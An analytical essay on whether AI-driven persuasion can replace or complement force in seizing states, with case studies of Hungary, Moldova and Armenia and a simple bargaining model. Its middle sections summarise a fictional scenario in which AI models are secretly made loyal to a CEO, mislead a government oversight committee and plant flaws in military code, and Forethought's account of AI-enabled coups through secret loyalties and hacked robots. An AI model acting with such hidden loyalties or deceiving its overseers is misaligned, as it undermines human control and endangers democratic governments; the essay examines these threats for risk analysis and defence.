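A government that is losing support can try to win it back with AI, but this failed in Hungary in April 2026. The ruling party, Fidesz, had been in power since 2010. It had a large network of friendly media and ran an AI-driven campaign, described in *Hungary’s 2026 election*, a study by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Fidesz still lost heavily to a new party, Tisza, which won 53 percent of the vote and 138 of 199 seats, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán conceded. He had far more means of persuasion than a foreign power usually has, but they did not keep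 him in office once he had to rely on votes.

### The case for substitution

Ambitious people have taken over states with ordinary human powers of persuasion, so replacing force would not require an AI that can talk anyone into anything. An AI could help one such person, or help several and then focus on whoever did best. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did until 1917. Some people have damaged their own lives through their attachment to today's chatbots, so at least some users are open to deep influence. But these users may be unusually vulnerable, and few of them are military commanders.

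Lenin, Napoleon Bonaparte and Hitler are weaker examples of persuasion replacing force than they seem, because persuasion won them armed followers, who then did what an outside army might have done. Armed workers and soldiers seized Petrograd for Lenin, and Napoleon's troops cleared the French legislature in 1799. Hitler became chancellor by appointment, but he had a private army of stormtroopers and soon had the police as well. An outsider who could recruit enough force inside a country would not have to send any, which matters for states far from any great power. The CIA did something like this in Iran in 1953.

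The most detailed account of a takeover through AI persuasion is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario that Alex Kastner published in October 2025. The head of the leading American AI company has an AI secretly train the company's later models to be loyal to him. These models exaggerate the risks of grabbing more power to talk members of a government oversight committee out of trying it, and they help persuade the government to merge rival AI projects into his. By late 2028 they run the software that ranks posts on most social media sites, or write its code. They advise almost everyone with ambitions, but give the CEO and his allies better advice. One of his allies wins the presidency, and the CEO gradually replaces the president's advisers with his own people until he makes the real decisions himself.

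An earlier draft of the scenario included a military coup. Kastner dropped it after deciding that an AI able to overcome the human military could probably also take over in a less heavy-handed way. He tentatively thinks that even an AI no better at politics than the best humans might succeed if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all.

The CEO has some force in reserve, because his AI has secretly planted flaws in the code of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. But since the flaws are secret, they can't frighten anyone into yielding. He rules through a lawful president, whose police and army keep doing their usual work. This is the best argument that persuasion could replace force, because a persuader who captures a legitimate government also gets the force that protects it. This arrangement works only while officials keep obeying. Quisling also claimed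 to head the lawful government, but most of his own ministers ignored him.

The scenario works only if AIs adopt the goals their developers give them, nobody else can detect a secret loyalty, and one company is well ahead of the others. The project's members put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator by any route, not just this one, at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. A commenter on Kastner's scenario guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by at most about ten. That would raise odds of one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

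Kastner also stresses that the CEO starts out powerful and admired. The CEO is already close to the government he captures, whereas a foreign power's small group of supporters usually isn't.

### The case against substitution

People change their behaviour when somebody exploits it, whereas a program keeps a flaw until a programmer fixes it. Officials who hear about one faked telephone call, for example, may start checking every call. The best counterargument is that a takeover has to succeed only once, and some targets have had only hours to decide whether to surrender. But this applies much less to governing afterwards, when the population has years to recognise the deception.

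The attacker's rivals will also have AI. A government can use it to detect a campaign, brief its officials and answer false claims. It also has the advantage that its officials already know and trust some of their colleagues. This defence could fail if the attacker had much better AI, which is why Kastner's scenario gives one company a lead of three to six months and then has it absorb its American rivals. A small state may have to rely on AI from foreign companies, and could be well behind a great power.

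The third problem is the trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which Maschmeyer illustrates with hacking. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took at least five years to develop. Hackers who tried to disrupt Ukraine's 2014 election prepared for only two months and failed because they did not know about the backups. AI might ease this trade-off for persuasion by studying thousands of officials at once, which no team of spies could do.

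But reaching more people also makes discovery more likely. If 300 officials each have a 1 percent chance of noticing the campaign and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. Controlling the people it persuades is even harder than avoiding discovery, because they can change their minds again or act on their new beliefs in ways nobody wanted. Propaganda can even mislead its makers. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* finds that Fidesz came to believe its own claims that it was bound to win, and that its leaders missed the danger because of friendly polls.

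The objections seem stronger than the replies when a foreign power tries to take over a state that is on guard against it. AI persuasion could more plausibly replace force when the persuader already holds high office or runs something the government depends on, and also has much better AI than anyone else.

### How persuasion makes a small force go further

The case for persuasion as a complement to force needs fewer assumptions. Under the yield-or-resist condition, a target gives in if the promise it receives is worth more than fighting, even after discounting for distrust. Suppose the target values its independence at 100 and would keep 40 by yielding. A war would reduce its payoff by 10, and it is not worried about its reputation. It has 10 military units, and its chance of keeping its independence by fighting equals its share of the two sides' total forces, as in Slantchev's basic model.

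| Chance the target gives the promise | Units the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 90 |
| 25% | More than 40 |
| 50% | More than 23 |
| 75% | More than 15 |
| 100% | More than 10 |

In this example, raising the target's trust in the attacker's promise from 25 to 75 percent cuts the force needed by more than half. The first gains in trust reduce it most. But even a target that trusts the promise completely will fight an attacker weaker than itself, so the attacker still needs some force.

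AI could make assurances more convincing by tailoring them to what each person stands to lose. In experiments on political opinions, using personal details made messages barely more persuasive, but a general worried about prosecution and a professor worried about a library need different promises. The Chinese communists needed many intermediaries to make such promises in Beiping, and AI could do some of that work far more cheaply.

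Faked evidence of strength instead makes fighting look worse to the target. Suppose the attacker has 20 units and the target sees a 25 percent chance that the attacker will keep its promise. Fighting is worth about 23 to the target and yielding is worth 10, so it fights. If fabricated videos and messages convince it that it faces 45 units, fighting seems worth only about 8, and it yields. The attacker can exaggerate its strength less if it also persuades the target to trust its promise. A target that sees a 50 percent chance of the promise being kept would yield if it believed the attacker had 25 units instead of 20.

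The attacker would then have to control the country with the 20 units it really had. If people found out how small the force was and resisted, the attacker might need the larger force. Persuasion therefore reduces the number of soldiers needed to get a surrender more than the number needed to control the country afterward.

### Why fakes can make real threats less convincing

Fakes are most convincing when they are rare. Suppose a cabinet thinks its enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees a video of a long armoured column. If every strong enemy would have such a video and only 5 percent of weak ones could fake it, the cabinet should be about 95 percent sure that the enemy is strong. Once every weak enemy can fake it, the video is worthless as evidence, so the cabinet should go back to 50 percent.

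When convincing fakes are easy to make, a strong attacker has to prove its strength in a way that is harder to fake, such as capturing a city, as the communists did at Tianjin. This could make some takeovers bloodier. A cabinet that has learned to distrust videos might also dismiss a real warning and fight a war it could not win, or fail to prepare for one it could have won. Real promises from an enemy leader would also be harder to believe.

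Governments can also prepare for fakes. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news channel's website. It showed him telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukrainian officials had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real one. The fake was crude. A better one might have fooled more people for an hour or two, but soldiers could still have telephoned their commanders to check.

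Cutting communications would keep the target from checking a fake in time. But cutting them across a whole country usually takes a cyberattack, sabotage or soldiers, so the operation would no longer rely on persuasion alone.

### Machines in place of soldiers

AI might also supply the force itself. *AI-enabled coups*, a report summary from the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Autonomous weapons and AI officials could do much of these people's work, and their makers could design them to obey a single person.

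Forethought describes two further dangers. An AI system could have a secret loyalty and pass it on to the systems it helps to build. A few executives or officials could also have sole use of the most capable AI, and use it to hack into military robots already in service or to design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

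Machines that obey one ruler could do the jobs for which persuasion is least suited. Robots of this kind would not stand aside or change sides the way police and soldiers did in 1989, and strikes would matter less if AI could replace the strikers. A ruler with such machines could stay in power even after losing nearly all support.

Forethought mainly expects such coups to come from heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officers seizing power in their own countries. But it also says that a foreign adversary could plant secret loyalties in AI systems. A state whose robots secretly obeyed another power would be in much the same position as the Baltic states after autumn 1939, with foreign garrisons already inside, except that it would not know. A takeover using those robots would be a takeover by force, so it would support the claim that force decides the outcome.

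This danger depends on armies relying heavily on machines that can act without people. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, though it expects these loyalties to be very hard to find.

### Moldova, September 2025

Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. President Maia Sandu and the ruling Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) wanted Moldova to join the European Union, and Russia wanted them out of power. United24 Media's *Russia spent €100 million to disrupt elections and EU referendum* notes that Russia has troops in Transnistria, a breakaway strip in the east of the country. But there are few of them, and Ukraine cuts them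 off from Russia, so Russia had to rely mainly on money and propaganda.

Estimates of the money vary enormously. In July 2025 Sandu accused Russia of setting aside up to €100 million (GMF's *Hybrid Threats to Democratic Processes in the EU’s Eastern Neighborhood* repeats the figure). After the vote, the PAS politician Igor Grosu said almost €400 million, according to Polskie Radio. Both had an interest in a high number. The amounts with better documentation are far smaller:

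- EDMO's *3rd FACT Elections Newsletter* (2025) reports that a network around Ilan Șor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch in Moscow, paid for more than 1,500 advertisements on Meta's platforms between April and July, at an estimated cost of €45,000.
- Moldova's security service said that one party, Heart of Moldova, had received about €1.2 million from Șor's organisation. The Supreme Court accepted this as plausible, which is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.
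- A BBC reporter joined a secret network that promised recruits 3,000 lei a month, roughly €150, to post pro-Russian material that they made with ChatGPT, as EDMO summarises.

DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes a network in which Russian-speaking "curators" assigned tasks to hundreds of recruits. The network published 12,655 posts between July and September. AI had made the writing cheaper, but Russia was still paying people to run the accounts.

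The fullest independent account comes from ODIHR (2026), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Its observers found unlabelled AI-generated videos, bots and newly created accounts that seemed to work together. One faked video contained a false promise that the price of gas would halve in September. Russian state media also spread an invented threat, a false story from Russia's foreign intelligence service that the EU would "occupy Moldova". Both campaign messages were aimed at voters rather than at a cabinet.

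Moldova had toughened its laws after Russian interference in 2024. Police and prosecutors carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people, but social media companies did not act on most of the roughly 1,000 removal requests. In the last two days before the vote, the election commission excluded Heart of Moldova and another party over alleged illegal funding. ODIHR criticised the timing because it left the parties too little time to appeal effectively.

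PAS won 50.2 percent of the vote and 55 of 101 seats, and the pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc won 24.2 percent and 26 seats, according to International IDEA's *Moldova* (2025). The opposition complained that PAS had no majority among voters inside Moldova and won only with votes from abroad, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre.

Russia had no army that could reach the capital, and its serious attempt to change Moldova's government failed. Nobody knows how PAS would have done without Russian interference, or how the excluded parties would have done if they had stayed on the ballot. The campaign also mixed AI-made content with bribery and cyberattacks, so the result is weak evidence about AI persuasion on its own. In October 2024 Moldovans had approved the goal of EU membership by only 50.35 to 49.65 percent, after what the prime minister called €200 million of Russian spending, according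 to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election*. An effect of one percentage point could have reversed that vote, but this would not have put a puppet government in power.

### Armenia, June 2026

Armenia's election of 7 June 2026 is a better example of persuasion combined with a threat. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan was moving the country away from Russia and towards the EU. During the campaign, Russia restricted Armenian exports, and Russian officials linked Armenia's economy and security to the result. On 9 May Vladimir Putin warned that Armenia risked a "Ukrainian scenario", according to RUSI's *Armenia's Election* (2026).

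The online campaign was very large. Storm-1516, a group with links to Russian military intelligence, targeted Armenia more often than any other country in the year to April 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Four questions (and expert answers) about Armenia’s elections* (2026). RUSI cites nearly 1,000 posts alleging Western interference, which got almost 4.7 million views in two months; Armenia has 2.5 million voters. Yet ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that false content from fake accounts did not feature prominently in the election campaign debate.

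Pashinyan's party won just under 50 percent of the vote and kept its majority. Strong Armenia, the party of the pro-Russian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan, came second with 23 percent. ICDS's *Armenia After the Election* (2026) says Russian pressure appears to have backfired.

The yield-or-resist condition suggests one reason. Russia has a military base at Gyumri in Armenia, but it shares no border with the country and its army was tied down in Ukraine, so an attack seemed unlikely. Many Armenians also doubted that Russia would protect them, because they thought Moscow had betrayed them in the 2020 war with Azerbaijan. Voters therefore had little reason to give in, and trade restrictions and faked videos did not change that.

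The government's conduct also makes the result harder to interpret. ODIHR found credible reports of pressure on voters to attend ruling-party events, and Karapetyan spent the campaign under house arrest. RUSI thinks Russia may have gained something, because Strong Armenia did twice as well as pollsters predicted. But one poll had put Pashinyan's party at only 32 percent, so the polls underestimated both sides and are a poor measure of what Russia achieved.

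Moscow may not have expected to win. A Russian newspaper reported in April that the Kremlin mainly wanted to rebuild a pro-Russian bloc in Armenian politics. The campaign began more than a year before the vote, seven months earlier than the comparable effort in Moldova. If Russia was trying to build a party for later elections, one defeat is weak evidence about whether long-term persuasion can work.
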